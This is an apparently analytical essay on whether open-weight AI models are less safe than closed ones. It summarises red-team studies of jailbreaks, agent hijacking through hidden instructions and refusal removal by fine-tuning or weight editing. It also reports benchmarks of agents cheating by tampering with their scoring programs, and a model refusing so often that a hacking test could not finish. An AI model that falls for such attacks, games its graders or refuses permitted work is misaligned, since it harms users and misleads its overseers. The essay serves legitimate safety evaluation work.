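Critics of open-weight models make two arguments, and both appear in the title of CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). The argument about manipulation is that the same attack is more likely to work on an open model than on a closed one, which testers can check by attacking both. The argument about oversight is that people who have the weights can, for example, retrain the model or run it without filters. This would apply even to an open model that had resisted all 750 of TELUS Digital's attacks.

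### How open models behave under attack

TELUS Digital praised the open model GLM 4.7. Its developer, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), released a successor, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. Three weeks later, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release.

One set of tests measured agent hijacking. An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to read email or edit a calendar, and an attacker hijacks it by hiding instructions in something it reads. A bank would face this risk if its assistant opened documents sent by customers. In TELUS Digital's test, by contrast, the attacker was the user. CAISI put each model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and tried to make it carry out four harmful tasks. The testers started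 with 31 publicly known attacks, picked the ones that worked best on each model in a trial round, and used those in the real test. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

The testers then used software that searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for more rounds than the other open models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test used a single harmful task, run five times with the instructions hidden in the same place, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

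GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, apparently because nobody had stated a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI scored whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the biology was correct.

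SaferAI, a nonprofit, got a similar result, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology that could be used for good or harm. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Frequent refusals also hinder defenders, who need to study exploits, as Hugging Face found when it was hacked.

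CAISI's comparison cannot show that openness caused the differences, because the open models it names are all Chinese and the closed models in its security tests all come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two companies' models held up best in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, so a comparison with Grok might have come out differently.

FAR.AI reported a much worse failure in a Chinese open model whose developer TELUS Digital left out of its benchmark. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but when the researchers repeated the requests using three different attacks, they succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. Under attack, the model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and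 coding, so it was not just complying with useless answers.

The three attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work. The quickest, which never failed, was a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for the model's predecessor, and it worked unchanged on the new version. It is also the most relevant to a bank because it required only an ordinary user message. The other two required control over parts of the conversation that a bank's customers normally cannot reach.

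Struppek and colleagues ran these attacks through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could add filters, so the result can't be explained by testing the model without its usual protections. But they did not report the same attacks on closed models. The result is therefore evidence against DeepSeek's safeguards, but it does not measure the gap between open and closed models.

The same model looked far safer in a test with older attacks. In July 2026, the cloud provider Ubicloud published scores on established public benchmarks for three open models and Claude Opus 4.8. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. The overall score also covers data protection and factual accuracy.

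| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Resisting jailbreaks | Resisting hidden instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 98.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 98.1 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 93.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (open) | 98.0 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 93.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 84.4 | 93.5 | 59.0 | 78.9 |

Two of the open models scored within a point and a half of Claude, while DeepSeek trailed those two by about 15 points. On these figures, choosing the right open model matters much more than choosing between open and closed. But DeepSeek scored 93.5 for jailbreaks even though FAR.AI's attacks on it almost always succeeded, which suggests that the public benchmarks are too easy. Developers can train against publicly known attacks. Some samples were also small, such as the 25 prompts about personal data.

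Gray Swan, an AI safety company, avoids the problem of familiar attacks by keeping its test items private. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) launched on December 1 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Two of the benchmarks, each covering 54 models, measure how often a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Astra helped in 1.4% of attempts on the chemical test and 2.9% on the biological one. Google's closed Gemini 4 Neon helped in 5.7% and 6.2%.

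The company also runs contests in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are, and it has paid out more than $1 million in prizes. The contest of November 16 to 27 ranked 24 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, a closed model, was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attacks succeeding. The easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from NVIDIA's open-weight family, at 11.4%. This fits the critics' argument, but two models are weak evidence about the other 22. A different Nemotron did well in F5's ranking, so this result does not establish how safe even NVIDIA's open models are.

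Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models fared worst in the tracker's results on autonomous agents, though some closed agents also did very badly. One benchmark counts how often an agent cheats at an ordinary task with no attacker involved, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and ran each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that those two companies train their agents unusually well but is weaker evidence about closed models as a group.

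*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a broader survey posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open and closed models are generally on par for safety and that open ones score notably lower only on biological risks. That exception agrees with CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 and with *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, in which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reports that a handful of highly capable closed models have the strongest protections.

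Testers thus find open models weaker most consistently in biology. That finding is serious for a government worried about weapons, but less useful to a bank, whose main problems in TELUS Digital's test were privacy, fraud and cybersecurity.

### Comparing products with bare models

Part of the gap in these tests may come from how the testers ran the models. For example, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, tests closed models with any filters their developers use and open models without filters.

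The index covers 56 models and combines five evaluations, four of them public. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to test whether models still refuse harmful requests when common attack techniques are used. Each model receives both harmful requests and harmless ones about the same kinds of harm. Its score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals. For example, if refusals counted twice as much, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would score only 67.

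The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or the abuse of children. Artificial Analysis left out data privacy for now because the right answer depends heavily on context. This makes the scores easier to defend but less informative for a bank. NVIDIA and Microsoft helped develop the list of risks that accompanies the index, and NVIDIA publishes open models, so the project is not wholly independent of companies with a stake in the results.

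CAISI set up its comparison with GLM-5.2 in much the same way. It tested the American models with all their public safeguards on, including any topic filters the developer had set up, and ran the open models on its own servers with no added safeguards. It warned that the results might differ on services that host the open models.

A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Let $p_o$ be the share of attacks that succeed against the bare open model, $p_c$ the share that would succeed against the closed model without its filters, and $c$ the share of those successes that the filters stop. The test then measures

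$$\text{gap} = p_o - p_c(1-c) = (p_o - p_c) + c\,p_c.$$

The term in parentheses is the difference between the models themselves, and $c\,p_c$ is the contribution of the filters. Suppose both models would fail 40% of the time on their own, and the filters stop three quarters of the closed model's failures. The measured failure rate is then 10% for the closed model and 40% for the open one, and the filters account for the entire 30-point gap.

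Whether it is fair to compare a bare open model with a protected closed one depends on the question. The comparison is realistic for a government that wants to know what a criminal could do, because a criminal who runs an open model will not install filters. A careful bank, however, will not run a bare model. It can put its own guardrail around an open model, and if that guardrail is as good as the one in the example, the failure rate falls from 40% to 10%. The bank needs a comparison of two finished products, which few testers make.

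The guardrail reply is a good one, but it means the bank must do work that the developer of a closed model would otherwise do. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one can catch what another misses. The developer of a downloaded model supplies only the training safeguards, so the bank has to buy or build the others, test them, and keep them current.

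The developer of a closed model can adjust its protections as it learns of new attacks. SecureBio found that models' scores on its tests changed from one day to the next, and took this as evidence that developers were modifying the models' safeguards. But a bank that tested a closed model in March may be using a differently protected service in April, which is a drawback for the bank, whereas a downloaded model stays the same until the bank changes it.

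### What publishing the weights permits

Critics also argue that developers lose control over how a model is used once people can run its weights on their own computers, a concern that would remain even if the test conditions were perfect. The developer of a closed model can monitor each account and cut off a user who seems to be planning an attack, but it can't do this when people run the model themselves. Z.ai can protect the version of GLM-5.2 that it hosts, as The Next Web points out, but those protections don't apply when someone runs the model elsewhere.

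People with the weights can also remove a model's trained refusals. They can fine-tune the model to comply, or use abliteration, which suppresses refusals by editing the weights directly. For this reason, CAISI treats its results on GLM-5.2's refusals as a "lower bound" on how easily people could misuse the model. Jailbreaking tests measure what an attacker can get through prompts, so they don't cover these methods.

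*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and that how readily it cooperates is the critical variable within that limit. By this reasoning, if anyone with the right skills can make an open-weight model cooperate, only its capability still limits the harm.

OpenAI took that view before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, its researchers acted as a well-equipped attacker would and fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. They also trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag hacking challenges, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software.

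The fine-tuned gpt-oss still performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability in biology and hacking, the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. This comparison and the finding that gpt-oss added little to what other open models could do in biology contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a better test for an open model than counting refusals, because it assumes that the refusals will not last. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and an outsider might find a better way to train it. The result also applies only to gpt-oss, and open models have become much more capable since then. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and that its hacking abilities matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

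The British government's AI Security Institute found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026). Through most of 2025, open models had trailed by six to ten months.

Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. The British institute and CAISI also tested Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot, on a simulated attack against a company's network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Its safeguards, like GLM-5.2's, did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

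As open models catch up with closed ones faster, careful closed developers can do less to protect everyone else. SecureBio argues that the strongest safeguards offer little practical security if capable open models that answer the same questions are freely available. A criminal blocked by Claude today might have to wait only half a year for an equally capable open model. This is a strong argument for governments to pay attention to releases, but it gives a bank no reason to avoid open models, because the criminal can download them either way.

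Closed models are also vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. FAR.AI showed in *Illusory Safety* (2025) that it could undo the safety training of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro through the fine-tuning that their developers offered, just as it could with an open model based on DeepSeek R1. But the developer of a closed model can inspect the training data, refuse the job or stop offering fine-tuning, while nobody can take these steps against someone who already has a model's weights.

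Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety unintentionally, and TELUS Digital notes that this can happen even with harmless data. Suppose a bank chooses an open model with a low attack success rate and trains it on thousands of old customer conversations so that it sounds more like the bank's staff. The new version may refuse less often, so the bank should not expect the published score to still apply. It can test the model again, and can train it to resist attacks during fine-tuning. Fine-tuned closed models carry the same risk, although owners of open weights can change more of the model without anyone else checking the result.

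A release is also permanent. DeepSeek could block the jailbreak posted on social media on its own service, but it cannot repair the copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that people already have. Struppek and colleagues argue that a shared jailbreak therefore permits widespread misuse indefinitely. A bank can install a repaired version or add a filter that recognizes the attack, but a criminal has reason to keep the version on which the jailbreak still works.

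Any rule about dangerous models must therefore take effect before release, while the developer still has control. CFG found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to publish the weights of advanced models. It proposes releasing models in tiers, with developers making a model more open only after assessing its risks and showing that it is safe. The requirements would fall mainly on the few models whose misuse could be catastrophic, and most weak models would be unaffected. But a developer in one country may release the kind of model that a developer in another has decided to withhold.

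### Limiting dangerous abilities before release

Since people can remove refusals, a developer might instead limit what the model can do, for example by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro (introduced in October 2026) before publishing the weights.

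Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro explains how the company measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls this account frank and unusual for a product launch. But outsiders could not check its numbers until Moonshot released the weights. Maier says the new model has the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. It may therefore still hold much of what the base model learned about hacking.

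Leaving material out of the training data protects against jailbreaks better than training a model to refuse, because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that the model lacks. An attacker would have to teach the model the missing material. For a model of roughly three trillion parameters, that takes a great deal of computing power, which would discourage most amateurs. A well-funded group could still do it, and an agent with web access could look up some of the material. Filtering the data may also make a model less useful to people who defend computer systems, because they need many of the same skills as attackers.

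Limiting one skill does not strengthen a model's refusals. In FAR.AI's tests, reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With one short, reusable jailbreak, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of them. Moonshot had reduced the model's hacking ability, but a jailbreak could still unlock nearly everything the model retained.

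A bank would gain little from such limits. An assistant can reveal a customer's balance because the bank gave it access to the account, so the developer could not have prevented the leak by removing information from the training data.

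## Does model size explain the gap between open and closed models?

A few extra small models can raise a group's average failure rate, and this may have happened with the Chinese models. If more of the open models than the closed ones were small, size may also explain why open models failed more often in the benchmark.

To illustrate how large this effect can be, suppose small models fail 86% of the time and large ones 20%, whether they are open or closed. The 86% comes from the benchmark, and the rest is invented.

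| Invented example | Small models (86% fail) | Large models (20% fail) | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 open models | 8 | 6 | 57.7% |
| 20 closed models | 2 | 18 | 26.6% |

Openness has no effect here, because an open model and a closed model of the same size always fail equally often. The averages are still 31 points apart. The whole gap comes from the share of small models in each group, multiplied by the difference that size makes:

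$$\left(\frac{8}{14}-\frac{2}{20}\right)\times(86-20)\approx 31.$$

But a real effect of openness could produce the same averages. Suppose only five of the 14 open models were small, and the nine large ones failed 42% of the time. The open average would again be 57.7%, but large open models would fail more than twice as often as large closed ones. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know how many small models are in each group and how the large ones scored.

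Whether to adjust for size depends on the question. A bank choosing between two large models needs the size-adjusted comparison, since it can pick an open model without picking a small one. Someone who wants to know how safe the open models now in circulation are needs the unadjusted average. Many of those models are small because developers often release small models openly so that people can run them on their own machines.

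### What the benchmark can separate

Most developers of closed models do not publish parameter counts, so the benchmark's class of models with 10 billion parameters or fewer is probably almost all open-weight. Within that class, researchers cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of openness. They could still study size by comparing small open models with large open ones, and openness by comparing large open models with large closed ones, a comparison that excludes the small models and their 86% failure rate.

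TELUS Digital reports that smaller models were the most vulnerable among both open and closed models, but it has not publicly explained how it judged the size of the closed ones. It may have used product tiers, such as the cheaper "mini" version of a model. Those versions can differ from the flagship in training as well as size.

TELUS Digital contrasts "small open-source models" with "large flagship models" on its download page. The two groups differ in size and probably also in openness, so comparing them cannot show which of the two matters. The company's claim that size mattered more than source may be correct, but this comparison does not support it.

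The public charts show a score for every model, so a reader could remove the small models and compare the rest. It is harder to tell how much this would prove.

### Counting models instead of prompts

The benchmark compares only 14 open models with 20 closed ones, so counting prompts instead of models makes the result look far more certain than it is. Suppose models fail 40% of the time on average, and their scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. Treating every reply as independent gives a margin of error of a quarter of a point on the gap between open and closed models, while treating each model as one observation gives a margin of about 21 points. A 31-point gap like the one in the invented example would exceed that larger margin, but a 15-point gap would not.

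*GYROval* (2026), a paper about measuring cultural values in language models, describes the mistake of counting repeated measurements as separate cases, which statisticians call pseudoreplication. It also gives the standard correction, the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF}=1+\rho(\bar n-1).$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average number of replies per model, about 18,000 in the benchmark, and $\rho$ measures how much more alike two replies from the same model are than two from different models. Dividing the total number of replies by the design effect gives the number of independent replies that would provide as much information. Under the assumptions above, $\rho$ is about 0.375 and the design effect is about 6,800, so the benchmark's 620,000 replies provide about as much information about models in general as 91 replies from 91 different models.

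Small panels also make ordinary significance tests unreliable. *GYROval* reports that with 11 to 20 models, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. The paper cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for the standard methods. The benchmark has 34 models, and removing the small ones would leave fewer.

Models from the same developer are not independent cases, and all of Anthropic's models in the test are closed. If Claude does well, the test cannot show whether that is because its weights are secret or because Anthropic trains its models unusually thoroughly.

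More prompts do help determine whether one particular model is safer than another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for comparing two models on the same questions, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends them to several models. The second paper compares six models on a general knowledge test and finds that the method can change which claims about their ranking are supported. Its conclusions are about those six models, but a claim about open models in general has to treat the tested models as a sample from a larger group.

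The most useful comparison would be between large open and large closed models released at about the same time, since newer models tend to resist attacks better. Both groups would need the same attacks and equivalent filters, and the margin of error would have to be calculated with each model as one observation. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 20 points, a 10-point margin of error would require just over 30 models in each group. With the six large open models and 18 large closed ones in the invented example, the margin would be about 20 points.

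Because the sizes of closed models are secret, researchers would probably have to match models by general ability instead. Artificial Analysis plots its safety scores against a measure of intelligence, though it runs the open models without filters. Gray Swan's tracker may be the best existing starting point because it lists release dates and labels models as open or closed, although its weapons benchmarks are less relevant to a bank.

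### Do larger models resist attacks better?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the clearest experiments on model size. It tested two open model families, Pythia (14 million to 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Most tests involved simple classification, such as deciding whether an email was spam. An attack added a short string of text, optimized by software, to make the model change a correct answer.

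Among models without safety training, larger ones resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. When Pythia models classified movie reviews, the attack worked almost every time on the smallest and less than 20% of the time on the largest. But on the spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one more than 50 times smaller. On a task comparing word lengths, size made no apparent difference.

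The results were more consistent for versions of Qwen2.5 that had already been through safety training. When asked harmful questions, each larger model resisted the attack better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each safety example. They tested this idea by repeatedly attacking their classifiers and training them on the attacks. Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, although each round took more computing power.

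Larger models also resisted the attack better when the researchers moved the attack string from the end of the message to slightly earlier. No model resisted it reliably when the string came at the beginning. Size thus seems to make safety training more effective but not to replace it.

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 open models with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters, using 70 harmful questions and 12 methods, from direct requests to elaborate jailbreaks. Size was almost unrelated to the average attack success rate, with a rank correlation of +0.11 on a scale where +1 would mean that the larger of two models always failed more often and −1 that it always failed less often.

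All 59 models would fall into TELUS Digital's "small" class, so this result does not contradict the finding that small models do worse than large ones. It does raise doubts about extending that pattern to the smallest models, as TELUS Digital does when it says the gap widens there. Wang and colleagues also tested two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters, so models from the same family can be compared across the 10-billion-parameter line. In the table, "rewritten request" refers to PAIR, in which another AI model keeps rewording the request to get past the target model's refusals.

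| Model | Parameters | Direct request | Rewritten request | Average of all 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2 Chat | 1.6 billion | 75.7% | 84.3% | 68.0% |
| StableLM 2 Chat | 12 billion | 18.6% | 75.7% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 35.7% | 78.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 22.9% | 72.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 20.0% | 72.9% | 40.6% |

The larger StableLM model was far better at refusing a direct request, but its advantage mostly disappeared when another model disguised the request. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did no better overall than the 4-billion-parameter one. Of these methods, PAIR is probably closest to TELUS Digital's attacks, which also come from an AI model and use ordinary language. If so, these two families give little reason to expect a sudden improvement just above 10 billion parameters. But they are only two families, and the largest models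 in the benchmark probably have far more than 14 billion parameters.

Tests that include larger models give mixed results. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025), by Giskard, reports no meaningful correlation between size and resistance to jailbreaks among models from leading companies. Larger models did better in a separate test of harmful content, such as dangerous instructions and unauthorized medical advice. This resembles the StableLM result, in which size helped more with plain requests than with tricks. Google DeepMind, whose models Giskard ranks, helped fund the project.

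*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 AI agents in 44 simulated workplaces. The organizers found only a limited correlation between an agent's resistance to attack and its size or ability. GPT-4.5, which they describe as about ten times larger than GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to break. All 22 agents used leading models of their time, so the contest is better evidence about differences among strong models than about the gap between strong and weak ones.

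Other researchers have linked resistance to attack with general ability instead of parameter count. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safety training from AI models and had them attack 29 target models, testing more than 600 attacker-target pairs. More capable targets were harder to break, and attacks succeeded much less often once the target scored higher than the attacker on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

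This is relevant to TELUS Digital's results because the company also used AI to write its attacks. If the attacking model was more capable than the small targets but less capable than the large ones, part of the difference in their results reflects the attacker's capability. A more capable attacker might break more of the large models and narrow the gap.

Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their ability predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety tuning, and they left the four out when calculating how closely the other models followed the trend. The four include Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, both of which would count as small in the benchmark.

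A smaller study, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), found that attacks tended to succeed less often against larger models, but it tested only seven models and the result was not statistically significant. The rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, and with seven models it must reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. Contrary to the overall trend, attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, twice as often as against a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

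### Why small models might be weaker

Small models may receive less safety training. Outsiders can't easily check how much each model received, but researchers have tested whether more would help. Wang and colleagues trained three vulnerable models, with 0.5, 1.6 and 4 billion parameters, on jailbreaks. The average success rate of attacks on them fell from 58% to 10%. This result and the early Llama models are strong evidence that a small model does not have to be easy to break. However, the training hardly helped against Crescendo, which builds up to a harmful request over several messages.

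Small models may also be worse at recognizing disguised requests, though the evidence for this is less direct. Among the 59 small models, those with more general knowledge were much better at refusing direct requests, with a rank correlation of −0.71 between knowledge and attack success. Under Crescendo attacks, models with more knowledge tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of +0.54.

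Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that a model must be able to follow a complicated trick to fall for it. To check this, they measured how relevant the models' replies were to the harmful request, and found that the families that seemed most resistant to complex attacks gave the least relevant replies. Weak understanding can thus make a model look safe, and Giskard gives the same explanation for small models that did well against encoded messages in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*. This kind of safety would be of little use to a bank, because a chatbot that cannot understand an attacker's prompt may also fail to understand customers.

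Something similar may happen when models act as agents. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that within the Qwen family, both usefulness and vulnerability to hidden instructions rose sharply from small to medium-sized models. One likely reason is that an agent can't do much damage unless it can carry out an attacker's instructions. But TELUS Digital tested models only in conversation, which requires less ability, so a small model can write an unsafe paragraph even if it couldn't complete a fraudulent transfer.

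Distillation is a third possible cause, because a small model may learn a larger one's skills without its refusals. Wang and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek R1 failed 28.9% of the time across the 12 methods. Two models of the same size, distilled from the same family of teachers but with safety examples included, failed 6.7% and 1.6% of the time. This suggests that distillation does not have to make a model less safe if the training examples include refusals, but the comparison was not a controlled experiment, and the three models may also have differed in other ways.

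Later stages of training can also affect safety. One common stage, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of replies to train a model to favor the better reply in each pair. A 2-billion-parameter version of MiniCPM complied with 18.6% of direct harmful requests before this stage and 45.7% after it. The researchers suspect that the training examples rewarded helpfulness but included too few cases in which the model should refuse. That would be a mistake in choosing the training data, which could happen with a model of any size.

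Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, which is called quantization. When Wang and colleagues compared ordinary and quantized versions of Qwen2.5, the quantized ones resisted attacks slightly better.

No one has published tests of these explanations on the small models in TELUS Digital's benchmark. Experiments on other models support inadequate safety training as the explanation better than size itself, and they show that developers can do much to correct it. If small models usually receive poorer safety training, size is still a useful warning sign for buyers, but a small model with unusually good safety training could be a better choice than a large one that was trained carelessly.

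### Differences between developers

Large models also differ widely in how well they resist attacks. Conley and Chang found that single-message attacks succeeded 2.74% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 18.10% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, both closed models. In Giskard's jailbreak test, every Anthropic model scored above 75% for resistance, while every Google model except Gemini 3 Pro scored below 50%.

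Open models vary just as much. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, tested 15 of them as agents in December 2026, according to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one to every model five times. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly three trillion parameters, had the second-lowest rate, 8.4%. The name "Small" does not specify an exact parameter count, but the results do not suggest that the biggest open model is always the safest. Arena plans to test closed models in the same way, which would allow a comparison on identical requests.

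The range of failure rates within a single company is the benchmark's best evidence that training choices matter. OpenAI's models failed between 9.7% and 65.7% of the time, which TELUS Digital cites as a sign that size alone does not guarantee safety. The models may differ in size, age and whether they reason before answering, so the spread cannot be attributed entirely to deliberate choices about strictness. But they all came from a company with the money and expertise to train a model that failed less than 10% of the time.

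## What should count as a failed refusal?

TELUS Digital says a safe refusal should "decline and stop", so it counts a reply that refuses but still engages with the request as a failure. Its reasons are that someone could misuse the added information and that the reply could damage the company's reputation.

Both reasons matter more for a bank's assistant than for a general chatbot. A bank's customers ask about accounts and payments, so the bank loses little if its assistant won't discuss weapons. If the assistant refuses to explain how staff review suspicious payments but then explains part of the process, the bank has leaked that part. A screenshot of a bank's chatbot discussing terrorism is embarrassing even if the text contains nothing dangerous. Leal said in TELUS Digital's summary that many models popular in live products behave this way.

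The rule is harder to defend in other cases. One of the benchmark's attack topics is self-harm, and TELUS Digital's description of refuse-but-engage includes replies that refuse and then offer "related context or resources". Read literally, this description covers an assistant that declines to describe methods of suicide and then gives the number of a crisis line. Few banks would want their assistant to omit the number. TELUS Digital has not said publicly how its judge scored such replies.

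The company's own product documentation shows that customers disagree about how strict the judge should be. Fuel iX's *User Guide*, which explains how Fortify customers can overrule the judge, describes a sufficient refusal as one with nothing after the refusal itself, and counts "redirection" among the additions that can make a refusal insufficient. But customers can mark a reply as safe if it touches on the attacker's topic without serving the attacker's goal. According to the guide, a single level of strictness had produced false alarms for permissive customers and missed real problems for strict ones, so Fortify now offers a judge that learns from each customer's corrections. A published ranking cannot adapt in this way because it needs the same judge for every model.

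### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI trains its models to do almost the opposite of declining and stopping. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse outright, which worked badly when the intent was unclear. For example, OpenAI's o3 worked out a complete firing circuit when a fireworks question was phrased in technical language, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

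The new training has two stages. In the first, examples teach the model to choose among answering in full, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining with a brief reason and some alternatives. In the second, the model writes replies to safety-related prompts, and two other models score each reply from 0 to 1, one for safety ($s$) and one for helpfulness ($h$). The reward is

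$$r = h \times s.$$

A dangerous reply gets no reward, however helpful it is. A flat refusal is safe but gets little reward because it hardly helps. If a flat refusal scored 0.1 for helpfulness and a refusal with good safety advice scored 0.7, the second would get seven times the reward. The model therefore learns to add safe, helpful content after it declines.

OpenAI also redefined unsafe help with wrongdoing as a reply that would make harmful action materially easier. For example, a model may give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, but not instructions that someone could follow. If the user states a clear intention to do harm, the model should decline to give even the overview.

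To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They gave both models about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use and collected four replies to each prompt. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was ambiguous and about as safe otherwise, apart from a small increase in failures on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Its safe replies to malicious prompts also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest score.

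People who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions about the two versions' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the other version's. They found the safe-completion version's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other version's more helpful 30% of the time.

Failures also became milder. Of the unsafe replies about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

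OpenAI tested its own models on prompts from a general chatbot, and a bank may not want its assistant to discuss car theft at all, however safely. The results are better evidence against TELUS Digital's first reason than its second. They show that a model can add useful information to a refusal without making it more dangerous, but OpenAI did not measure whether the response would embarrass a company.

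### One question and three replies

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant how the "safe account" scam works. In this scam, a caller claims that the customer's money is in danger and must go into a new account, which the caller controls. The assistant cannot tell whether the customer is worried about a call or planning to make one. It might reply in any of these ways:

- **Flat refusal:** It says that it can't help with that.
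- **Refusal plus advice:** It declines to explain how to run the scam. It adds that the bank never asks customers to move money for safety, and that anyone who gets such a call should hang up and ring the number on their card.
- **Full recipe:** It supplies a script for the call, a way to disguise the caller's number, and a route for moving the stolen money.

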